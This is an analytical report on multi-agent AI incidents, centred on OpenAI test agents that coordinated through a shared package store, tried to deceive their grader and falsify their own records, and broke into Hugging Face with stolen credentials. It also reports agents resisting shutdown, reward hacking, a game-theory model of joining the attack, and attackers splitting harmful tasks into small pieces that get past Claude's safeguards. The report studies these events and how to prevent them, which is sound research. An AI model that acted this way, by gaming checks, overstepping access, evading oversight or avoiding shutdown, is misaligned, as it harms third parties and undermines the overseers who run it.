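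This closely resembles the polling game with more players, so it is weaker evidence that the agents' similarity was the cause. In that game, fast polling is the best response whatever the others do, so agents running on different models would have the same reason to flood the queue. Copies of one model may still make the flood worse by finding the same shortcut at the same time.

Conventional software can also overload a server without anyone intending it. Metadata's *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026) models a server that can process three requests per round and receives at most two new ones. This is normally safe, but if a brief shock leaves a backlog, clients resend their unanswered requests, and the duplicates can keep the server overloaded after the shock has passed. A flood of requests from agents might similarly outlast its cause.

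Agents' similarity can also undermine their cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. But in the one-round games of Sinishaw and colleagues, copies often cooperated. Similarity makes agents more likely to make the same choice, but doesn't determine whether they cooperate or defect. If the agents in the repeated game knew which round was last, they may also have defected for the same reason a cartel collapses when its members know its final day.

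Using a mixture of models to prevent overload can backfire. A study summarised by Science to Startup varied the mix of models in a population of agents, whether agents learned individually from experience, whether they formed groups, and how scarce resources were. When resources were scarce, a greater variety of models and individual learning both increased dangerous overload, while group formation reduced it. When resources were abundant, variety and learning helped bring overload close to zero. An owner therefore needs to know how much spare capacity a system has before relying on variety to protect it.

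Correlated behaviour can also remove a safeguard people might expect from a large group, that somebody will object. Anderson suggests that this correlation may help explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face.

### From the test to deployed systems

How often agents sabotage each other in practice depends on how often they come into conflict and how often conflict leads to sabotage. The migration experiment provides evidence only about the second. The researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory orders and administrator rights, which rarely occur together in normal use, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* The paper also notes that every agent was a Claude model.

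With 120 runs per model, chance is unlikely to explain the large difference between Mythos 5 and the two oldest models. But all the runs used the same scenario, so the ranking might change with another task, fewer permissions or agents from several companies. The job-queue figures are even weaker evidence because they come from a single run.

Anthropic says the experiment was inspired by behaviour it had seen in real deployment, but does not describe the case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a likely candidate from the company's internal use. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, and a fault sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many shut down agents sharing these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that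 a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning.

These agents had no contradictory orders, so competing for shared resources without knowing about each other was apparently enough to start a conflict. They also ran on Mythos 5, which reached a truce in 98% of the migration runs, so a model that is good at ending such conflicts may still start them.

Anthropic observed only this one case and calls such conflicts very rare, less common than other problems that appeared in under 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. But that percentage is based on all monitored responses, including any from agents working alone, which can't conflict with another agent. A company planning to run several agents in one workspace would need to know the rate of conflict among agents that share one, which could be far higher than 0.01%.

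## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other through a system they all used, and hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment, by contrast, fought over a server they shared without knowing about each other.

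Two investigations published on 26 August provide most of the public evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in, the security failures that allowed it and the likely causes.

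### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But all the agents could download software from the same internal package store.

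About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many agents had a task they could not complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be hacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

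Agents had built such boards before. In May, an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy traffic brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand why the communication mattered.

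### From a request for help to a break-in

The main events, with times in UTC, were as follows.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages in the package store. Late in the evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task asks for help, which starts the main board. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 July | Agents start large joint projects to deceive the test's grader. They also take over a virtual computer that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and later use it as a base for the attack. |
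| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posts them on the board. |
| 11 July | At about 04:40, the same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. Hundreds of others turn to the attack. At about 16:00, an agent runs its own commands on a server, and the group starts to spread through the company's systems. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. At about 01:30, many agents suddenly stop running, including the main coordinators. Others go on collecting credentials and private data. |
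| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face locks them out. |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Those totals imply that 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but some of the rest had probably finished before it began or arrived after it. Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and found that over 90% of them joined. This is a better measure of how readily agents took part.

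Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a separate alert that agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### A check that OpenAI never ran

Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without hacking the program. They did not think this would be enough, because some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on *how* an agent obtained its flag. An agent that had not used the specified weakness would fail even with the right answer.

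OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The agents' belief was reasonable given what they had read, but it was hard to test because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so it could not learn its grade and report back. Newcomers heard about the supposed check from agents already on the board. Many agents also thought they had ruined their chances by seeing the calculated flag, since it might show up in their records during grading. They described themselves as "poisoned" and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at the flag.

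The agents therefore wanted to deceive a grader they knew very little about. Their joint projects included replacing the programs with easier ones, interfering with the grading, and falsifying the records of their own actions, which some agents managed to do in small tests. They targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, or other clues about how the grading worked.

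The agents found nothing that helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents tried to outwit the grading system but misunderstood it. Some were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag. Many attackers probably never submitted an answer, because their runs ended without warning on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped the runs but do not know what it was.

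### How the agents organised the work

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The new agent became the main coordinator of the efforts to deceive the grader. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

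Many of these agents passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

No single agent controlled the board, however. The coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew mainly because every agent could see the others' useful discoveries. One agent found a way to extract data, a second repeated it and posted instructions, and a third dropped its own project to set up a place on the board to organise the work. Agents then specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called "lanes". The agent that had first run commands on a Hugging Face server became one of several that assigned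 others to lanes.

The attack continued after its main coordinators stopped running. An AI analysis of the records identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity on the board fell sharply, but according to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code about 23 hours later. The credentials and tools were already on the board, where any agent could get them, and at least one new coordinator had emerged by 13 July.

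Agents that shared files and accounts also needed rules about who could change them. An item could have an owner, and agents could veto a plan or ask each other to hold off. In one case, a file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to. The teammate checked how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate for taking over, and said it would hold off on changes and keep watch.

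At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that its work had apparently been overwritten despite its request to hold. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking the queue the sender's group was using.

Any agent could also post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages had the same author. That day, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages. Signatures make impersonation harder, but they would not have stopped one agent from creating several identities, as in a Sybil attack. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

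It is unclear how much this organisation helped. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents did not find a general way to deceive the grader during the period studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

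Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chance of completing its own task. For example, to find out whether a broken program would be replaced with an easier one, an agent had to crash the program it was supposed to hack, and it would probably not get that program back. Other experiments produced information about the grading only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The results could help the group but not the agent that took the risk.

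The main coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, especially agents with little computing budget left. Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off by two hours, another told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget, but also fairness and the value to the group. It apparently decided to run the experiment, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

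An agent that believes it is poisoned gives up little by volunteering, because it expects to fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that had first suggested learning about the grading this way was fairly confident that it had the right flag. It prepared its own experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed too high for the likely benefit.

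Self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behavior, though. Agents routinely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. An agent could have used the others' work without contributing anything, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that did.

### Why they joined the attack

The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Most had more than one reason for joining.

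| Reason for joining | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
| Another agent assigned them, or they were dividing up the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
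| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

About 60% of the attackers joined mainly because of the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, a clue about the grading or both. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, most attackers joined because they hoped to get something useful for their task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

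Agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One noted that attacking an outside company went beyond the task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others ruled out some actions. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials. The agent that had found the first credentials vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

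A few agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, so Anderson's earlier remark that no agent was known to have tried to stop the attack is out of date.

There is still no evidence that any agent reported it. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no obvious way to reach anyone. Agents sometimes raised concerns on the board instead, as though the group were the proper authority.

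### Did the group make its members worse?

The board may have drawn agents into behaviour they would have avoided alone, or it may have brought together agents that were already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson leans towards thinking the group made things worse, but points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Such agents might readily accept "peers doing it" as justification for what they already wanted to do.

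The board seems to have attracted a particular kind of agent. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Those 1,200 were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them to do more reasoning, probably because they had more time to run out of legitimate ideas.

Some agents had also been willing to misuse other people's credentials before the July board existed. On 13 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face using a login token that someone had accidentally made public. OpenAI's description does not mention any encouragement from other agents. This was far less serious than breaking into Hugging Face's servers, but it suggests that the group did not have to teach its members to misuse credentials.

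The agents also appear to have influenced each other. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not authorise harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no right to give it. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped considering what would help their own task and began to pursue whatever might help the group.

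Working as a group made the agents more capable. Few would have needed to find their own way into Hugging Face, because any agent could use a method that another had posted. An agent that would never have put days of work into an attack could join one that was already succeeding.

Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without a board, and counting how many try to attack an outside company. But OpenAI locked away the research model after the incident and says that even its own researchers cannot use it. The evidence suggests that the board brought together agents that were ready to cheat and then helped them do something much more serious. It does not show how many would have attacked Hugging Face, or tried to, on their own.

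### What the models learned in training

OpenAI thinks training taught the models some of this behaviour. It trains some models to split a job among subagents, helper agents that communicate through an official tool. In these exercises, agents do better when they cooperate. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised other ways to communicate. It believes these agents had generalised from the exercises where cooperation was allowed.

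Communication between agents often began by accident. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, perhaps as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and detect that other agents were present. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The research model was also in training while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned from that directly.

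Anderson interprets OpenAI's account to mean that subagent training also made agents more willing to defer to each other. This would help explain why they accepted assignments from unfamiliar agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to the METR and Redwood team, but the team's investigation did not cover the causes.

Subagent training is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI has not published a comparison between this model and a similar one without that training, which would test it. Anderson would find the incident less worrying if subagent training largely explains it. If agents instead learn to band together simply because it helps them succeed, changing one type of training might not be enough.

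Other parts of training may have mattered as much. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by cheating. One agent, told to recreate software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, agents also became more likely to probe systems they had no reason to touch. A model that has learned to persist, look for shortcuts and seek help from other agents could be especially hard to contain when its task is impossible.

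OpenAI also acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early warning signs. It says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not experiment on the research model that carried out most of the attack.

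On their second visit, they had records from about 285 agents, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI gave them more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. To test how complete this collection was, they chose 100 messages from the board at random and could match 99 of them to agents in it. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so missing data is no longer the most serious problem.

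A bigger concern is that AI agents did most of the analysis. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, too long for three people to read. The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of data, and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. When one attacker submitted harmful code with an innocent-sounding description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

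Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack, may have chosen examples that make the attackers look better intentioned, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. They did not catch it lying but cannot rule out that it did. The individual messages they quote are therefore stronger evidence than their broader claims about how often agents did something, most of which rely on the model's judgement.

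Outsiders had been asking for more information since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not set a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack for others to study.

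When the investigation came out, critics objected to calling it independent. OpenAI had chosen the questions and the dates, and it could remove any information that was not already public. METR and Redwood would also need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents. Some critics thought the investigators should have refused to continue without fuller records of how the cooperation began, since agents were already using a message board on 26 June. Others praised the investigators' work and criticized OpenAI's terms.

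Wijk and colleagues respond to some of this. They say that METR took no payment apart from the free computing, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they said they needed it. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

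This reply rebuts the charge that OpenAI dictated the findings more convincingly than the charge that it influenced how the investigators presented them. Evidence of the attack itself also comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had detected the theft of some of the same credentials before OpenAI contacted it, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's package store. But the account of how and why the agents cooperated depends almost entirely on records that OpenAI selected and supplied.

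## Can game theory explain the Hugging Face attack?

Most of the agents on the message board joined the attack, 100 of them in a single hour. In October 2026, the mathematician P. Jameson Graber published *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, which models how each agent decided whether to join. Graber tests the model on a timeline that Wijk and colleagues released with their report. The timeline shows when each of 1,206 agents started, first read the board, joined the attack and stopped.

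### Many small players

A *mean field game* is a model of many small, interchangeable players who each respond to the combined behavior of all the players rather than to particular rivals. For example, commuters choose when to drive to work based on how heavy they expect traffic to be, and their choices together determine the traffic. The game is in equilibrium when those choices produce the traffic that the commuters expected.

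In Graber's model, each agent decides when, if ever, to join the attack, based on how many others are on the board and how many are attacking. It already knows the correct answer to its task but fears that the grader will check how it got it. An agent that joins cannot leave. This is close to what happened, since only 28 of 684 recorded attackers stopped attacking while they were still running.

The model takes it as given that the agents reach the board, but Graber also explains which agents would want to read it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of a check. Reading the board gives it the answer but makes it fail if there is a check, so it expects a 40% chance of passing. An agent with an impossible task would gain from reading, because its chance would otherwise be 0, while an agent sure of solving its task honestly would drop from 100% to 40%. This fits the finding that most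 tasks discussed on the board were ones no AI model had ever solved.

### The threshold for joining

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The probability an agent gives to the grader checking how it got its answer |
| ψ | The rate at which an attacker expects to find a way to pass the check itself |
| a | How much each attacker adds to the rate of finding a method that works for everyone |
| ε | How much an agent values the benefit to others, from 0 to just under 1 |
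| M | The number of agents on the board, with M̄ as its peak |
| η | The perceived hazard, meaning the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught and score 0 |

Let a pass be worth 1. An agent that stays out passes only if there is no check, so its expected score is 1 − π. If it attacks and finds a way to pass, its score rises by π. If someone catches it, it loses the 1 − π it would have had. It may also value the chance of finding a method for the other agents on the board, each of which would gain π too. Its gain from attacking for a moment is therefore proportional to

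**π(ψ + εaM) − (1 − π)η**

In words, this is the belief that the grader checks answers, times the attackers' reach, minus the perceived hazard. The hazard counts for less when π is high, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose. Attacking is most attractive when the board is fullest, so Graber sets M to its peak and finds the belief at which the gain is zero:

π\*\* = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄)

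Some invented values show how this threshold moves.

| Situation | η | ψ | εaM̄ | π\*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the benefit to others | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Agents value the benefit to others | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| The same agents, but with a higher risk of being caught | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Attackers have no reach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that thinks a check is 50% likely stays out if it ignores the benefit to the others, because its expected gain (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) is smaller than its expected loss (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). If it values their benefit as in the second row, its expected gain rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is larger than the loss, so it attacks.

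Graber proves that when the agents' shared belief is at or below the threshold, no agent can gain by attacking, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is one in which nobody attacks. Above the threshold, at least some agents attack, provided that some are present while the board is full enough. If the belief is also above η/(η + ψ), an attacker's own prospects are enough to justify attacking, and every agent attacks at some point. In the second row, nobody attacks at beliefs up to 1/3, some agents may attack between 1/3 and 2/3, and all of them attack above 2/3.

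### Changing the setting instead of the agent

Much of AI safety research tries to change the agents, for example by training them to refuse. Graber instead treats their characteristics as partly unknown and asks which settings would leave them with no reason to attack. In the formula, a large enough change to the agents' belief, the attackers' reach or the perceived hazard prevents the attack.

If agents are certain that there is no check, π is 0 and nobody attacks, whatever the other values are. But an operator who announces that cheating will go unnoticed can no longer learn much from the test. A more believable check gives agents more reason to attack it. In one of Graber's simulations with invented values, nobody attacked when agents thought a check was 20% likely, about two thirds did at 28%, and all did by 40%. Agents act on what they believe about the grader, whatever it really does,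 and OpenAI's agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI never ran.

Graber prefers to put the grading and its evidence out of the agents' reach. The threshold then rises to 1, so no agent attacks at any belief short of certainty, as long as attacking carries some risk. Graber admits that this result is nearly true by definition, since agents in the model have no other reason to attack. An operator can still learn from it which piece of security engineering matters most, without knowing what the agents want.

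An operator can also raise the perceived hazard, for example by planting decoy credentials that trigger an alarm when someone uses them. To stop an attack, the perceived hazard η must be at least π/(1 − π) times the attackers' reach. With a reach of 2, η must be at least 2 if agents think a check is 50% likely, and at least 18 if they think it is 90% likely. Agents that watch others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the hazard.

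Another option is to offer stuck agents a reward that they would lose by attacking. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), OpenAI's expanded graders now also give credit to a model that recognises that its task is broken, asks for clarification or stops safely. Graber's model has no such reward, but one is easy to add. With a hazard of 1 and a reach of 2, agents gain nothing by attacking once an honest report earns at least two thirds of the credit for a full pass, however sure they are that a check exists. The agents would have to believe in the reward, as they believed in the check.

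Experiments support the idea that the setting matters. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another.

The outcome also depends on the agent. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) recreated parts of the incident using public models and simulated peers. Agents rarely asked their peers for help, and how often they did depended strongly on the notes that other agents seemed to have left. Models asked much more often when told that they had been trained to collaborate. In another test, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents 2% of the time, compared with 92% for its successor, GLM 5.3, so the two models could respond very differently to the same board.

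### A rush without a bank run

When many players suddenly do the same thing, they may be encouraging each other. In a bank run, each withdrawal makes the bank more likely to fail, which gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw. Economists call actions *strategic complements* if each player has more reason to act when others do, and *strategic substitutes* if each has less.

Attacks are substitutes in Graber's basic model, meaning that an agent has less reason to attack when more of the others do. This holds at least at the beliefs where agents might attack. Each extra attacker makes it more likely that someone will soon find a method that works for everyone, and an agent that waits can use that method without risk. Having more agents on the board does make attacking more attractive, because there are more agents to help, whether or not they attack.

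A rush can still happen if a public event affects everyone at once. People in a park all run for shelter when it starts to rain, without copying each other. During the attack, agents posted discoveries that increased what any attacker could achieve, and each discovery lowered the threshold for every agent that read it. A sudden rise in the number of attackers therefore does not by itself show that agents joined because others had.

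Graber also tried a version in which attackers' searches lead to a discovery that makes attacking more worthwhile. This version can have two equilibria. In a simulation with an invented population and a belief of 40%, nobody attacked if the calculation started with no attackers, but 70% did if it started with everyone attacking. An attack that has begun could therefore continue at a belief too low to have started it, so a defender would need to act beforehand. The incident provides little support for this version, because when Graber used the real population, the equilibria that resembled the attack either vanished or stopped resembling it once the calculation used shorter time steps.

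### How the model did against the record

The timeline counts about 22% of the agents on the board as taking part in the attack from the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July. This probably includes agents that were still looking for a way in. The share then climbed to 92% over about 13 hours. Graber compared each version of the model with six features of the record:

- the share of all agents that ever attacked (57%)
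- the early plateau at 22%
- the time when half of those present were attacking (about 09:30 on 11 July)
- the share attacking late that day (92%)
- the largest number that joined in one hour (100)
- how much longer attackers had left to run than other agents when they reached the board (a median of 26 hours, compared with 7).

| Version of the model | What it matched | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
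| All agents share one belief, and their reach is fixed | Total share and timing | No plateau, at most 77% attacking late on, and 309 joining in one hour |
| Attackers' searches produce the discoveries | No lasting improvement | Discoveries usually came after the rush |
| Graber enters the real times of six discoveries | Total share, timing, late share and attackers' longer running time | No plateau, and at least 260 joining in one hour |
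| Agents also hold different beliefs | Everything except the late share | 76 to 80% attacking late on |
| Agents also cannot foresee the discoveries and do not affect each other | Everything except the late share | 83% attacking late on |

The basic model did worse than a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. Its typical error in the cumulative share of attackers was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the curve. It could not produce a plateau because its agents all shared one belief, so no stable minority wanted to attack while the rest did not. The agents also saw the same news at the same time, so too many joined at once. Delaying the news spread out the rush but did not produce a plateau.

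Letting beliefs vary among agents solved both problems, and the typical error fell to about 2 points in the final version. That version assumes that the perceived hazard is ten times an attacker's starting reach, that each discovery doubles that reach, and that agents ignore the benefit to others. With the paper's spread of beliefs, these settings give roughly the following thresholds and shares.

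| Event (UTC) | Threshold | Agents with a belief above it |
|---|---|---|
| The board opens | 91% | 19% |
| Discovery on 10 July, about 09:40 | 83% | 21% |
| Discovery on 10 July, about 11:55 | 71% | 26% |
| Discovery on 11 July, about 04:40 | 56% | 35% |
| Discovery on 11 July, about 08:20 | 38% | 49% |
| Discovery on 11 July, about 11:10 | 24% | 67% |
| Discovery on 11 July, about 16:00 | 14% | 85% |

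Some agents attack from the start because they are almost sure of a check, and these agents form the plateau. Others never attack because they strongly doubt it, and the rest join in stages as the threshold falls. The two discoveries on 10 July have little effect because few agents put the probability of a check between 71% and 91%.

The model still leaves too many agents out of the attack at the end. Of the 565 agents on the board at 22:00 on 11 July, only 39 had never attacked and 9 had stopped. Graber assumed that the agents' beliefs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, raising the late share to the real level made either the total share too high or the plateau too low.

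### A few agents made the discoveries

Graber had to enter the discovery times because no version of the model could produce them. If discoveries come from attackers' searches, their rate depends on the number of attackers, so a discovery cannot start an attack that nobody has joined. Agents that expect a useful discovery also tend to wait for it, which leaves fewer agents to make it. A single discovery typically came 11 hours after the rush it was supposed to cause, and when knowledge built up gradually, the typical delay was 20 hours. When Graber made a fifth of the agents willing to attack from the beginning, the model could match both the plateau and the timing, but only if 72 to 78% of all agents attacked.

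The real discoveries occurred roughly once per thousand hours of the attackers' combined running time. The messages link them to particular agents, which suggests that they didn't depend only on total effort. The agent that found the exposed credentials had taken up a request on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent made the discovery that set off the rush. A mean field game cannot represent one agent having this much influence, because it treats every agent as too small to affect the total.

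Graber therefore divides the population into about a dozen agents that made discoveries and coordinated others, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged the results, and about 700 that used them. The model describes only the last group. Mathematicians have studied mean field games with an added "major player", whose choices affect everyone. Graber knows of none in which that player's discoveries permanently change the timing of everyone else's actions, and suggests building one.

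### What would test the explanation?

The final version implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain there was a check, while a tenth to a fifth did not believe there was one. OpenAI could compare these estimates with the agents' written reasoning, but the published timeline contains only times.

Without that comparison, the apparent spread of beliefs could reflect some other difference between the agents. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that some agents refused to attack on ethical grounds, and in the timeline they look the same as agents that doubt the check. An agent that joins because it takes another's message as an order also looks the same as one that has weighed the risks. Any mixture of eager and reluctant agents might produce a similar curve if six events made attacking steadily more attractive. Graber notes the resemblance to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978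 model of crowds, in which people join once a signal passes their personal threshold.

Information is also missing on whether and when each agent received an assignment from a coordinator. With it, researchers could compare agents that arrived in the same hour with the same time left. If those with assignments joined earlier or more often, named individuals mattered even among the followers, and the mean field assumption would be wrong for them too. Other predictions can't be tested with this incident. For example, 246 agents stopped within the same 15 minutes on 12 July, so attackers and non-attackers present at the same moment differed too little in time left to compare them on it.

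Graber presents the paper as a demonstration that such models can be built and can fail, not as proof that they work in general. The results are more credible because Graber set the standards for a match in advance and listed predictions, including some that turned out wrong, before most of the later tests. But Graber designed each version after seeing how earlier ones had failed on the same data, and searched thousands of settings for the best fit. Graber also entered the discovery times into the model, which supplied much of the timing it then matched. Some of the standards were also loose. For example, a version in which 100% of agents were attacking late on counted as matching the real 92%.

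The best evidence for the model is that it reproduces attackers' longer running time, which Graber did not use to choose the settings. The paper's conclusion attributes this result to interaction between agents, but the final version of the model, whose agents do not interact, also reproduces it. Game theory helped Graber find the thresholds, but the followers could have produced the same record of who joined and when without responding strategically to each other.

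A controlled experiment could test the central claim more directly. Researchers could give agents the same impossible task, tell some that the grader checks how they got their answers and others that it does not, and count how many attack. The model predicts more attacks among those told about the check. Work by Slocum and colleagues suggests that such a test is possible with public models but difficult to control, because some of their agents found and read the code that scored them, then changed their behaviour to suit it. The researchers had to discard those runs.

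## What do other public incidents show?

In some other public incidents, people directed the agents, unlike in the Hugging Face attack. In others, a single agent caused most of the trouble, or an ordinary security flaw exposed a site that agents used. The difference matters for prevention because banning an attacker's accounts can stop someone who directs many agents, but it can't stop a company's own agents from cooperating during a test.

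### Attackers who directed groups of agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation in which attackers used groups of Claude agents to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

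Human attackers chose the targets and built a system in which Claude split each attack into small technical tasks for other Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Researchers found the same weakness in the experiments where they split up harmful tasks.

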